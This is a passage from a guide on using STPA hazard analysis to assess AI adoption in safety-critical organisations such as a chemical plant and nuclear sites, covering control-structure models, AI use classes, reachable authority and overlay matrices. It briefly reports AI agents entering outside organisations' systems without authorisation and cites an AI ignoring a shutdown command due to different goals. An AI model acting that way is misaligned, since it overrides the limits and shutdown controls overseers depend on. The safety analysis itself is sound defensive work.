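- the job it does and the role of the person using it
- the information that goes into it
- who relies on the output, and for which decision
- whether that person knows that AI produced it
- who checks it, and against what
- what people do when it is unavailable

The handover example shows why the fourth entry matters. The diagram would have the same arrow labelled "shift handover" from one shift to the next whether the outgoing operator wrote the note or a chatbot condensed it. If the chatbot left out a sticking valve, the incoming operator would have no reason to suspect the note was incomplete. The analyst should therefore mark on the arrow anything that selects or rewrites the information it carries.

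Approval belongs in a separate column, since a tool does the same job in the control loop whether or not management has approved it. Lack of approval does, however, show a gap at the level above, where management is responsible for how staff exchange safety information but has no feedback about one of the ways they do it. If the analysts find no unapproved AI in the interviews, they should record where they looked and not conclude that there is none.

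### Checking the model with the people in it

Analysts can find some mistakes by checking the model themselves. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking that each physical process has at least one controller, that responsibilities do not conflict or leave gaps, and that each controller has the commands and feedback its responsibilities require. In an as-is model, a failed check may mean that there is a mistake in the diagram or a problem in the organisation, and only someone who knows the work can tell which. Leveson and Thomas therefore call for experts on the current organisation to review the model, and for more than one reviewer because each may know only part of the organisation.

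De Troya and colleagues tested a wider kind of review in a study of Avola, a program that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers decide whether citizens qualify for welfare benefits. The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two staff of a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers first drew a map from the public register and other public documents, then printed it on large sheets. In two three-hour workshops, six of the eight participants corrected and extended the map, alone and then together, using a worksheet. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA themselves.

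The groups added different things to the map. Municipal staff added the political levels above the program, including the aldermen who commission it and use the risk assessments to decide whether to approve it. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and organisations that support young people. One of the ombudsman's staff observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Only two people from each group took part in the mapping stage, so the study cannot separate the effect of someone's role from that of personal interests or experience.

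De Troya and colleagues used the maps, interviews and documents to identify hazards they could not have seen in the register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, a gradual decline in the program's performance, and citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. The decline in performance depends on a missing feedback path. Complaints about a case go to its caseworker, and the municipality's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights indicated that nobody tracked error rates. If nobody collects the complaints and looks for patterns, the developer may never hear of an error that affects many people.

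It is less clear how much of this came from the participatory mapping. An analyst could have thought of wrongful denial without a workshop, and the information about error rates came from a document the municipality shared with the researchers. The workshops' clearest contributions were adding people and institutions to the map and raising questions about parts of it that outsiders could not understand. No caseworkers took part, although one of the main scenarios concerns a caseworker who trusts the program too readily. That scenario is plausible, but the study did not observe it. An organisation using the same approach should include the people who operate the tool as well as those who govern it.

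Analysts can easily reuse the worksheet's questions, which cover where participants would place themselves on the map, what is missing from it, which parts they would like in more detail, and what assumptions they had to make. The first is a good opening question for almost any reviewer. If a maintenance technician cannot find a place on the chemical plant's diagram, the analysts have probably missed a control loop.

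Joe and colleagues relied on a narrower source of knowledge for a separate STPA of preventive maintenance at nuclear plants. They modelled a generic plant, drawing heavily on one author's experience at many sites, and planned to validate the result with other specialists. They found missing communication links between parts of the organisation at the same level just by inspecting the control structure, and the full analysis produced six system-level constraints and 27 design requirements. A generic model can help staff decide where to look for weaknesses, but it cannot establish whether their plant has them. To check this, Joe and colleagues recommend simple methods that staff can use themselves. Two of them report from experience that workers in trucking, rail and manufacturing have drawn most of their own control structures, with analysts mainly facilitating, but they give no measurements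 of how accurate the diagrams were.

As a harder test, analysts take a past incident that they did not use to build the model and try to find a place in the model for every person, command and piece of information involved. If the model of the nuclear plant had contained only "maintenance" and "operations", the subcontractor's crew would have had no place in it. Anything the analysts cannot place shows them what to add. Passing the test does not prove that the model is complete, and two teams could still draw the same organisation differently.

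### When to stop adding detail

According to Leveson and Thomas, an analysis can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. A model for the overlay needs more, but a diagram with every employee and sensor would take so long to build that the organisation would change before anyone used it.

A practical test for splitting a box is whether the people or machines in it have different information, authority or tools. The subcontractor's crew and the foreman who inspected the site for them belong in separate boxes, because the foreman lacked the crew's knowledge of the cable routes and was not responsible for installing the cables. A single box labelled "contractor" would have hidden that the wrong person inspected the site. Three operators with the same screens, instructions and authority can share a box, but if one of them starts using a chatbot, that operator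 needs a separate box.

The same test applies to arrows. One arrow labelled "Start-up instructions" is detailed enough if one department writes and issues them all. If engineers write the technical steps and a supervisor adds the timings, two arrows are better, because AI could later be used for one and not the other.

Analysts should also state where they chose to end the model. Joe and colleagues placed the boundary of their maintenance model at senior corporate management and left out the nuclear regulator, which they considered beyond the plant's direct influence. That was reasonable for a study of improving a plant's own maintenance. A study of AI adoption should include the regulator, as the boundary test in step 1 requires. It can show the regulator as a single box, as long as the model includes the permits and inspections that connect the regulator to the plant.

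The finished model needs a date and an owner, because the structure it describes will keep changing. Thomas and colleagues give a software example in which an engineer repairs a live service by hand in an emergency, so the service no longer matches the system's internal record. When someone who may not know about the repair later orders a return to the previous version, the system detects the mismatch and blocks the change to avoid overwriting the repair. A model of a control structure can go out of date in the same way if a plant makes a temporary arrangement during a busy month and nobody tells the model's owner.

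## Sorting possible AI uses into classes without naming models

To compare AI with the as-is control structure, analysts also need to describe the AI without depending on a particular product. They can do this by sorting possible uses into AI use classes. Uses in the same class do the same job at the same kind of place in a control loop.

Classes based on what today's AI models do well would go out of date, as happened when engineers sorted tasks this way for earlier machines. The Fitts List of 1951 credits people with improvising, exercising judgement and perceiving patterns of light and sound, and machines with repetitive work and deductive reasoning. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that machines now match or beat people at some tasks that once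 seemed uniquely human. Operators' needs are more stable. Those running a chemical reactor, for example, will still need to know its temperature in ten years' time.

### What to record about each use

"Uses a language model" is a poor class. At the chemical plant, a language model could condense alarms for the operators, draft start-up instructions, search old incident reports or send commands to a valve through other software. Each use would affect a different part of the control structure, so an analyst who knew only that a tool used a language model would not know which part to examine.

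Sorting by technique also separates tools that affect operators in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), a plan from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides AI into machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, and hybrids of these. A supplier could build an alarm summary with any of them, and operators would still see a shorter list of alarms than the plant produced. Such divisions also change over time. EASA's first roadmap, in 2020, concentrated on machine learning, and the agency widened the scope three years later, mainly because strict safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods.

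"Summarises plant alarms for the operator" is a much better class. It gives a job and a recipient, so an analyst can find the arrow it would change before anyone has spoken to a supplier. The analyst then needs a few more details to judge how much the change could matter. For the chemical plant, they might be:

| Attribute | Entry for the alarm summary |
|---|---|
| Job | Condenses active alarms into a few lines of text |
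| Inputs | Alarm signals from the control computer; operators can still open the full list |
| Recipient | Operators |
| Authority to act | None |
| Time for human review | Two minutes in the fastest overheating case |
| Change after installation | Supplier can issue updates; the plant approves each one |

The entry for inputs includes the full alarm list because operators need something to check the summary against. Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), says operators are expected to catch wrong information by comparing it with other sources, but omissions and bias can be much harder to notice than plain errors. If the summary replaced the full list, an operator would have little chance of noticing a missing alarm.

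The same AI output can have different effects depending on who receives it. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper on AI in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) argues that analysts should ask who uses an AI system's output and what they use it for. A summary of last month's alarms might help an engineer plan maintenance, while a summary of current alarms affects what an operator does next. The recipient can also be another machine, and the output may then take effect before anyone sees it.

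The authority entry should describe what the AI can do with its output, however complicated the processing that produces it. Adelard gives the example of an access system that combines sophisticated facial recognition with other sensors but can only open a door or keep it shut.

Review time runs from when the output arrives until the last moment a correction could prevent the hazard. The process sets this limit, so analysts can estimate it without knowing which AI product would be used. They should then judge whether it is long enough for the staff who would be on shift after adoption. As Adelard notes, an organisation may adopt AI partly to employ less skilled and cheaper people. Two minutes may be enough for a veteran but not for someone who has never run the reactor by hand.

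An AI system's behaviour can change after installation if the supplier updates it or it keeps learning from new data. When engineers fix a fault in conventional software, they can usually show that the fix does not affect unrelated functions. Adelard explains that retraining a machine-learning model can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unconnected to what the engineers changed, so test results apply only to the version tested. Adelard considers continuous learning acceptable only where any future behaviour would be tolerable. An unchanged model can also get worse if its inputs drift, for example because a sensor ages. Analysts should therefore record who can change the system and which changes at the plant could make it less accurate.

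The AI technique matters later, in step 4, when analysts have a candidate product and search for causes. Bye separates conventional machine-learning algorithms, which engineers can to some extent check for consistent answers, from large language models, which may invent answers. He writes that being right 94 per cent of the time may suit some purposes, but nuclear process control needs failure rates nearer one in a million. Distinguishing between techniques does not help an analyst find where a product would sit in the control structure, and Bye thinks a system's use should determine the requirements for checking it, whatever technology it contains.

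### What existing schemes capture and miss

The most widely used starting point comes from automation research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that engineers can automate four kinds of function, each to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. These functions correspond fairly closely to parts of a control loop. Automating acquisition or analysis changes the controller's feedback and process model, automating selection changes how the controller decides, and automating execution changes who or what issues the command. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination.

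The four functions do not distinguish a tool that selects actions for an operator from one that selects plants for a regulator to inspect. They also leave out review time and later changes to the software. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. That would be a serious fault if analysts used the functions to predict how well operators would work with a tool. It matters less for sorting, because an analyst can classify an alarm summary as analysis without assuming anything about how an operator will react to it.

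Other schemes sort by authority. Adelard proposes four levels for nuclear sites:

- Information: the AI informs operators and suggests no action
- Advice: the AI suggests actions, which operators must actively accept
- Limited control: the AI takes simple actions of limited scope without prior approval, while an operator can intervene
- Full autonomy: the AI plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight

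Analysts can apply these levels before anyone has chosen a product, and the levels separate AI that can act from AI that cannot. However, the advice level is too broad for an adoption analysis. Adelard uses it for AI in design and predictive maintenance as well as for suggestions to an operator during a fault, although an engineer may have a week to check a maintenance forecast, far longer than the operator has to check a suggestion.

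Aviation has a comparable scheme. EASA defines six levels of AI by how much agency and oversight people keep, according to the *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. SESAR JU relates its own automation levels to EASA's and describes the human role at its levels 1 to 4. At level 1, an air traffic controller makes every decision, using an overview of the feasible options. At level 2, the automation proposes the best solution, and the controller evaluates it and improves it where necessary. At level 3, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation should guide and can override it. At level 4, the automation runs by itself under supervision and suggests returning to a lower level when it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for.

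A scheme with a single level for advice would make it easy to overlook the difference between levels 1 and 2. That difference matters because a controller who sees only one proposed solution may never think of the others. The roles, however, describe what a person is supposed to do, so an analyst still has to find out whether the person has the time and information to do it.

Levels also draw attention away from the moment when control passes between a person and a machine. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of automation and applies STPA to handovers at the two levels where people share control with the machine or supervise it. It describes a machine that requests help too late and a person who takes over without knowing the state of the reactor. The analysis does not test a particular design, but the paper cites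 a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, where a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was left incomplete and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The authority entry should therefore include who can take control from whom, and what triggers the handover.

The US Department of Homeland Security takes a broader view in its 2024 guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that government agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI across their sectors, and that the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, developed ten categories to make them easier to interpret and discuss. An organisation could use such a list to check for uses it has missed outside the control room. The categories are less suited to hazard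 analysis, because the analyst has to establish the recipient and the authority for each use separately.

### Positions in the control loop

The control archetypes of Barrett and colleagues come closest to sorting AI by its place in a control structure. An archetype is a simplified diagram of control relationships. In the simplest ones, a person controls an AI system directly or controls a larger system that contains one. In others, an automated controller, which may contain AI, sits between the person and the process, or the person uses AI as an aid in controlling the process.

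Their remaining archetypes show how control loops affect one another. Loops can form a hierarchy, from an operating process up through management to regulators, or sit side by side and interact. The loops that apply while engineers design an AI system also differ from those that apply while people operate it. Some loops contain a person or AI agent who tries to subvert control. Barrett and colleagues say the list is probably incomplete.

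Their detailed analysis covers AI inside the controlled process. It leaves out AI that assists or replaces the controller, as well as management layers and interactions between separate systems. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag possible bomb threats. For the staff who supervise the agent, it is part of the controlled process. For an officer who receives a flag and decides whether to send the police, the agent supplies feedback. An organisation that buys AI for its control room will mostly be in the officer's position, or will have handed the officer's decision to the AI.

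Some of Barrett and colleagues' findings still apply. They describe a controller who overestimates an AI system and relies on it for a task beyond its ability, and an operator could make the same mistake with an advisory tool. They also describe AI that acts faster than its human controller can respond, so the person has to predict what it will do. Other causes on their list, such as an AI system that ignores a shutdown command because it has different goals, matter more for AI that acts than for an alarm summary. They suggest that practitioners build and share similar lists for other archetypes. For AI that assists or replaces a controller, their paper therefore identifies the AI's position in the control loop, but the analyst has to work out the causes from STPA's general guidance.

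### Six working classes

None of these schemes combines position, authority and review time. The following set draws on several of them and is a proposal to adapt, not an established standard.

| Class | What the AI does | Example at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Collects, selects or interprets information for a controller | Summarises alarms for operators |
| Advising | Recommends a decision that takes effect only if a controller accepts it | Recommends stopping a batch |
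| Preparing | Produces instructions, plans, designs or software for later use | Drafts start-up instructions |
| Bounded control | Issues commands within limits that something other than the AI enforces | Adjusts cooling water above a fixed minimum |
| Open-ended control | Plans and issues sequences of commands across several processes | Runs a whole reactor start-up |
| Embedded | Works inside something that a controller has to control | Steers a contractor's inspection robot |

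Analysts can define narrower classes within each broad one, such as "summarises plant alarms for the operator" under informing. The classes apply at every level of the control structure. For example, an AI that condenses safety reports for a regulator is informing, and if it recommends which plant to inspect, it is advising.

The informing class combines information acquisition and information analysis from the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, because both change what a controller believes about the process. The entry for the job can state which of the two is involved. The advising class corresponds to decision and action selection in the same scheme, as long as a person still has to accept the choice.

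Bounded and open-ended control follow Adelard's distinction between limited control and full autonomy. Bye describes a machine-learning agent in the chemical industry that controlled the level of a tank where a conventional controller would not work. Engineers can test such an agent for its intended use if they confine its inputs and outputs, but the limits have to be safe in combination. At the chemical plant, a low water flow may be harmless before the catalyst arrives and dangerous afterwards, so separate limits on water and catalyst would not be enough. With open-ended control, Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions the AI might take, let alone decide which are safe.

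Preparing needs its own class because its effects appear late. Bye distinguishes AI inside the control loop, where it influences the plant in real time, from offline uses such as maintenance and design. He expects offline uses to be easier to oversee because people have more time, but notes that maintenance can introduce hidden weaknesses that affect safety later. The extra time helps only if people use it to review the AI's work, and AI-drafted instructions could go unreviewed, as the operators' own instructions did at Moerdijk.

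The embedded class covers the position that Barrett and colleagues analysed. An AI's class depends on whose control loop the analyst is examining. The inspection robot's AI steers the robot, so it is a controller in the robot's loop. For the site supervisor, who must keep the robot away from the reactor, the robot and its AI are part of the controlled process. An analyst who examines both loops should enter the AI once for each.

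### Borderline cases

An alarm summary falls between two of the levels in the nuclear scheme. Adelard counts a display of synthesised plant data as information but counts AI that highlights anomalies as advice, and a summary may do both. The analyst can class an output as advising if it names or clearly implies an action, such as "Stop the batch", and otherwise as informing, as with "Cooling water flow is low". If the answer is unclear, advising is the better choice. Adelard notes that the concerns at a lower level of autonomy normally apply at higher levels too, so the analyst will still ask whether the information is correct.

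The test for separating advising from bounded control is whether the tool acts when the operator does nothing. Suppose a tool recommends reducing the catalyst flow and makes the change itself unless an operator objects within 30 seconds. It belongs in bounded control, even if the supplier calls this a recommendation. A tool that waits indefinitely for approval belongs in advising, even if operators approve nearly everything, because the operator still issues the command. Such over-reliance is a reason to examine the tool closely in step 3.

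Dickerson and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, for example when operators become overloaded. They report that US nuclear guidance does not yet adequately address what should trigger these changes. The analyst can classify such a tool by the greatest authority it can have, and record what causes it to gain or lose that authority. A tool that usually advises on cooling water but controls it when the operators are busy belongs in the bounded control class. Operators also have the least attention to spare for checking the tool during those busy periods.

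A tool can change class without any change to its software. Bye describes AI that searches old incident reports for engineers looking for ways to improve a plant. He sees no regulatory concern in this use, because the structured results only make the reports more useful. That seems too generous if engineers come to rely on the search, because a search that missed earlier incidents like those at Shell's other plants could give hazard analysts false confidence. Bye becomes concerned when someone connects the tool to the control room and it advises operators during a disturbance. The original use belongs in the preparing class and the new one in the advising class, where people have minutes instead of days to review the output, so each use needs a separate entry.

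AI can also shape a controller that contains no AI. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. If a model writes part of the program that opens the reactor's valves, the finished program may be entirely conventional, and an inventory of AI systems would omit it. This use belongs in the "preparing" class because the AI helped write the rules the control computer follows.

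Agents are harder to classify because they link several jobs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists agents that act on users' prompts among the newer possible uses of AI in critical infrastructure. At the chemical plant, a maintenance agent might read vibration data from the pumps, decide which pump needs attention, write the work instructions and book a crew. Taken separately, these jobs fall into the informing, advising, preparing and bounded control classes.

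The analyst should make an entry for each job and another for the whole agent under open-ended control. The separate entries show which parts of the control structure each job could affect, and the combined entry covers what happens between jobs. If four people did this work, the planner might question a strange vibration reading, or the crew's supervisor might notice that the instructions were for the wrong pump. An agent could carry the same error through all four jobs in seconds. If the plant required a planner to approve the choice of pump before the agent continued, that job would be classed as advising, and the combined entry would have to show where the agent waits for approval.

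### Assigned and reachable authority

All the classes so far depend on what an organisation intends the AI to do. An AI system's assigned authority is what the organisation permits it to do, while its reachable authority is everything it could do with the accounts, connections and tools available to it. The two can differ widely even for a modest tool. If the alarm summary runs under an operator's login, it may be able to send commands to the control computer, although it is assigned only to read alarms and write text.

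The distinction between assigned and reachable authority builds on the nuclear sources' discussion of limits. Adelard describes several ways to restrict an AI component from outside. The component's design may allow only a fixed range of output values, conventional software may cap the output, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far. These limits hold whatever the model produces. An instruction that the AI should only read alarms is much weaker, because it works only if the AI follows it. In 2026, AI agents at more than one developer entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation, which shows that an agent's assigned task may not limit what it does.

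A tool may also have access that nobody noticed when they installed it. Bye asks analysts to look for hidden links between systems that everyone believes to be separate. He writes that nuclear plants have no direct link between administrative and plant systems but may have a weak one, and his diagram of a plant includes a dotted line from the cybersecurity centre to the control room. CSET draws a similar lesson from the earlier spread of network connections, which let infrastructure operators monitor and run equipment remotely but also gave attackers new ways in.

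Analysts can record reachable authority before anyone chooses a product, because much of it depends on the organisation's own systems. They can ask the IT staff which account the tool would use, what that account can read and change, and which other systems it can connect to. Reachable authority also includes the ability to send messages, because an agent that can email the maintenance contractor could get a valve closed without any connection to the valve. If nobody has decided which account the tool would use, the entry should read "undecided", since "none" would suggest that someone had checked.

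It is better to classify a tool by its assigned job and record its reachable authority as a seventh attribute. Many office assistants can send email and open shared files, so classifying tools by the most they could reach would put most of these assistants in open-ended control, and the classes would no longer help anyone set priorities. Where the AI can reach more than its job requires, the organisation can remove the extra access or include the extra control actions when it compares the tool with the control structure. This attribute also needs checking when permissions change, because an administrator who gives the operators' accounts a new function may also give it to the alarm summary.

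## Overlaying AI use classes on the control structure

The overlay compares each AI use class with each element of the as-is control structure. Brief searches found no published study that does this with STPA, though one may exist. The procedure below therefore combines parts of several sources and has no track record as a whole.

### The closest published work

Bye comes closest to an overlay. He starts with an automatic loop that controls the level in a tank, then adds the safety system that shuts a nuclear plant down, the operators in the control room, and the maintenance and engineering staff outside it. At each stage he marks where AI could go, such as filtering alarms before the operators see them or bypassing the control room to run the plant. He doesn't use STPA or discuss AI uses at the level of senior management or the regulator. He mostly raises the possible effects as questions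 for research and does not trace them to hazards.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by CISA with security agencies from Australia and elsewhere, contains a table of example AI applications arranged by the Purdue Model, a widely used hierarchy of the devices and networks in an industrial site. An analyst could use the table to find AI that a control-room study would miss, or to work out what a tool can reach over the network. The table is a poor substitute for a control structure, because two tools on the same network may do different jobs, such as displaying a temperature and opening a valve.

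Most studies that apply STPA to AI begin with AI already in place. Barrett and colleagues give analysts prompts for finding the causes of lost control in a system that contains AI, and de Troya and colleagues model the process around a program that caseworkers already use. Mascherona and colleagues start from levels of automation for a generic reactor. Their questions are useful once an analyst has found a place where AI could be used, but none of these studies searches an existing organisation for such places.

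### The control structure as a graph

Analysts are less likely to skip something if they treat the control structure as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. The points are the boxes in the diagram, and the arrows are the control actions, the feedback paths and any horizontal connections between controllers. Each controller also contains the decisions it makes and its process models.

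For the overlay, an element is any arrow, decision, process model or controlled process. The chemical plant's table of responsibilities lists seven control actions (one for each valve, and five others) and seven feedback paths. Each of the four controllers has a decision and a process model, and four of the plant's five boxes are controlled by another box. That makes 26 elements, so with six AI use classes, the analysts must make 6 × 26 = 156 comparisons. Most will take a few seconds, but a model with 200 elements would need 1,200 comparisons.

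One extension of STPA shows that analysts can learn a good deal from the structure alone. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), an MIT thesis on air traffic management, describes Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). STECA uses formal equations to check a new system's early concept for incomplete control loops, constraints it does not fully account for, and unclear or inconsistent sharing of responsibilities. None of these checks needs a failure rate. An organisation could repeat them on its diagram after drawing in a possible AI use, although STECA was not designed for that purpose.

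### The overlay, step by step

1. Give every element of the as-is control structure a number. Keep the label that shows the evidence for it, and include the elements marked as missing.
2. Take one AI use class and one element. Ask whether AI of that class could attach there, which means that it could read, produce, alter or replace something at that point.
3. If the answer is no, write down the reason. If nobody knows, write down what would settle it.
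4. If the answer is yes, name the kind of change and redraw the control loop around the element with the AI in it.
5. Trace a path from the element to the decision it supports, then to the controller's responsibility, the safety constraint and the hazard. If the path reaches a hazard, flag the element.
6. In the same entry, record any safety gain and the assumptions behind the answers.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every pair of class and element, then once more for any arrows added in step 4.
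8. Examine the flagged links together for combined effects, and rank them.

Informing tools usually attach to feedback and process models, advising tools to decisions, and both control classes to control actions. Preparing tools usually attach to whatever a controller will use later, such as a start-up instruction or a decision rule, and embedded AI to a controlled process. Unlikely pairings of class and location are still worth a quick check, because a tool's reachable authority may go beyond its assigned job.

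Analysts should read "could" in step 2 fairly strictly, answering no only for a reason that lies in the plant or the organisation, such as a hard-wired safety circuit that has no data connection. "Today's models aren't reliable enough" is a weak reason, since it may stop being true within months and people sometimes adopt unreliable tools anyway. Legal restrictions can also rule out less than they appear to. If the law requires a named inspector to sign a permit, AI cannot issue the permit, but it can still recommend one.

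Because the threshold for a yes is so low, analysts will answer yes often, and a matrix that flags nearly everything is of little use. Tracing each link to a hazard removes some entries, and ranking puts the rest in order. A small team may still have to start with the control actions connected to its worst losses and leave other cells unexamined. It should label those cells as unexamined so that readers don't mistake them for a no.

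Missing elements belong in the comparison because AI might supply them or depend on them. If the chemical plant's operators have no display of the water flow rate, a tool that recommends when to stop the batch may lack that information too.

The trace in step 5 works back through the reasoning analysts used to build the control structure. Poh documents a similar trace for his own design, linking each control action and feedback path to a responsibility, and each responsibility to a requirement and the STPA scenario that made it necessary. If analysts cannot trace an element to a hazard, the element may not affect safety, or the list of hazards may be incomplete, as it would be without the hazard about confidential data.

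The results go into a matrix with a row for each element and a column for each class. A cell has room only for a short code, so a longer entry sits behind each yes. For the alarm summary at the chemical plant, one entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | F-5: reactor temperature, to the operators (observed) |
| Class and use | Informing: summarises plant alarms for the operator |
| Could it attach? | Yes, the signals are already digital |
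| Kind of change | Feedback is summarised |
| Trace | Belief about overheating → decision to stop the batch → SC-1 → H-1 → L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| Possible gain | Operators notice a rising temperature sooner when many alarms sound |
| Assumption | Operators can still open the full alarm list |

### Kinds of change

An AI use can change only a limited number of things in a control loop, so a short vocabulary is enough for most entries. One use can cause several of these changes at once.

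| Change | What happens in the diagram | Example at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A new controller enters | A new box sends commands | AI adjusts the cooling water alongside the control computer |
| AI filters or summarises feedback | The arrow stays but its content changes | Operators read five lines in place of 200 alarms |
| AI proposes or takes a decision | Part or all of a decision leaves its box | AI recommends stopping the batch |
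| A command comes faster or from another party | The arrow changes its timing or starting point | An agent books the maintenance crew, which the planner used to do |
| A link disappears | An arrow falls out of use | Operators stop telephoning the technician before a restart |
| A link appears | A new arrow becomes necessary | Operators have to watch the AI and be able to switch it off |

Adding a controller can disrupt existing controllers that have not changed. Poh illustrates this with the Überlingen collision, which did not involve AI. TCAS was added to an air traffic system in which ground controllers were already responsible for preventing collisions. It was not connected to the ground controllers, who learned of a TCAS instruction only if a crew reported it by radio. The procedure for conflicting instructions was to always obey TCAS, but the crew that obeyed the ground controller had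 trained differently.

TCAS is a useful safeguard in most cases, but an analyst who considered only its arrow to the crew would miss the danger that appears when the loop is redrawn to show who else commands the same aircraft. Poh's rule for such cases is that if two responsibilities depend on the same information, and no control action carries it, the controllers need a way to keep their versions consistent. At the chemical plant, the control computer and an AI that adjusts the cooling water would both need to know whether catalyst was flowing, so the redrawn loop should contain an arrow between them. If no supplier could provide that link, the analysts would have found a serious objection before seeing a product.

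Filtering can happen far from the machinery. Crombie (2025) applies STPA to a language-processing system that picks out risks for the executives of Aerospace, a space-industry organisation. It looks for risks that affect several customers, such as a shortage of consumables at a launch base. If the system overlooked one, the executives would receive no report of it and could easily take that as good news. As with the handover notes, the analyst should mark the filtering on the arrow.

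A decision can move from one controller to another without any change to the equipment. Poh summarises a study by Horney of uncrewed aircraft flying in formation with a piloted one. In one version the pilot decided the shape of the formation, and in the other the uncrewed aircraft did. Horney analysed the two versions separately with STPA and used the unsafe control actions and scenarios to show the difficulties of each. An overlay entry should likewise name the decision and who now makes it, since "AI assists with formation flying" would cover both versions.

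Issuing the same commands faster still counts as a change. Suppose a supervisor takes an hour to issue a series of start-up orders and an AI tool could issue them in a minute. With the tool, the order to admit catalyst might arrive before the cooling water has reached its full rate. The supervisor's slower pace also gives other people time to notice a mistake, although nobody designed it as a safeguard.

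Adopting AI can remove links from the control structure without anyone proposing to remove them. A plan to buy an AI assistant, for example, is unlikely to mention that operators may stop calling the maintenance technician. For every yes in the matrix, analysts can ask the people involved which conversations, visits or documents they would need less, and should label the answers as predictions.

New links are easier to foresee, because some of them follow from the arrangement between person and machine. Mascherona and colleagues list seven generic control actions that arise when a person and a machine share control of a reactor or the person supervises the machine. The person has to watch for conditions that call for a takeover, ask for control back, take it, and later return it. The machine has to check for the same conditions, request a takeover, and sometimes take control from a person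 who has stopped responding. Under supervisory control, the machine also sends status updates and summaries of its actions, and the person periodically reviews its decisions. A tool that relieves an operator of routine work may therefore add less familiar duties. The procedure includes a second pass because AI could also be used on these new links, for instance to summarise the first AI's actions for the operator.

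### What a cell-by-cell check misses

ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, warns in its description of STPA that components which seem safe in isolation may interact in ways that erode safety. Because a matrix divides the organisation into small pieces, analysts have to look at flagged links together. Twenty flagged links make 190 pairs, too many to discuss one at a time, so grouping the links by what they have in common is more practical.

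Different controllers may use AI tools from the same supplier. Suppose the operators use one AI tool to choose start-up settings, and a safety engineer uses another to check them. If each tool misses a certain dangerous error one time in ten, and the misses are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If both tools run on the same underlying model and fail on the same cases, both will miss it one time in ten, and the check adds nothing. These figures are invented, and real products probably fall between the two cases. But each cell would look satisfactory on its own, because each would include a check by somebody else.

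Bye asks whether AI will bring common causes of failure that nobody is thinking about now, but he has no data. A recent incident shows the pattern with a different kind of shared dependency, on power and wireless communication. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Pimentel and Guska (2026) describe how the loss of both in San Francisco in December 2025 brought a fleet of Waymo robotaxis to a standstill, blocking several intersections. In their model, remote operators can direct the cars only by wireless, and the traffic lights depend on the power grid. One blackout could put out the traffic lights, cut the cars off from remote operators and increase the number of cars that need their help, even if every car is in working order. Their workshop slides don't establish how much each of these effects contributed to the standstill.

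Pimentel and Guska's control structures distinguish visual, wireless, electrical and power-grid connections. An overlay could similarly record the supplier, underlying model, data source, network and power supply that each flagged link depends on. Sorting the matrix by each of these in turn groups the links that share a dependency. The supplier entry will be empty until someone chooses a product, but analysts can already note which pairs of uses must not share a supplier.

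The most important pairs are those in which one party is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. In a nuclear plant, a separate safety system shuts the reactor down if normal control fails. Bye explains that engineers protect this safety system through diverse designs and analogue backup. If AI is confined to the normal control loop, the case for safety can rest on the traditional safety system. An analyst should look for anything that weakens this separation, even indirectly. For example, the same AI might help to tune the normal controls and also decide when to test the shutdown valves.

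When AI tools are used at two levels, an omission by the first can carry over into the second. Suppose one tool at the chemical plant summarizes alarms for the shift log, and another summarizes a month of shift logs for management. The first tool leaves out a sticking valve. An operator could find it in the full alarm list, so the entry for the first tool looks acceptable. But management's tool never receives that list, and the managers may not know it exists. They see no valve problems in the monthly summary and cut the maintenance budget.

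Analysts can test for this on the graph by copying the control structure, deleting every feedback arrow that AI selects or rewrites, and checking whether any route still runs from the reactor to each controller. If none reaches the managers, everything they know about the reactor has passed through AI. That may be tolerable if the tools are good and somebody samples the original records, but it is worth knowing and can't be read from any single cell. A route that remains may still be inadequate, since an annual inspection won't reveal a valve that began to stick last week.

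A person can also be a shared dependency. The entries for six different tools might each say "The operator checks the output", which is reasonable for any one tool, but the plant may have only one operator on duty at night. Pimentel and Guska's loss scenarios include remote operators becoming overloaded. Analysts can count in a few minutes how often the same role appears as the safeguard, and they should ask whether one disturbance could require all those checks at once. It often would, because disturbances cause the tools to produce output.

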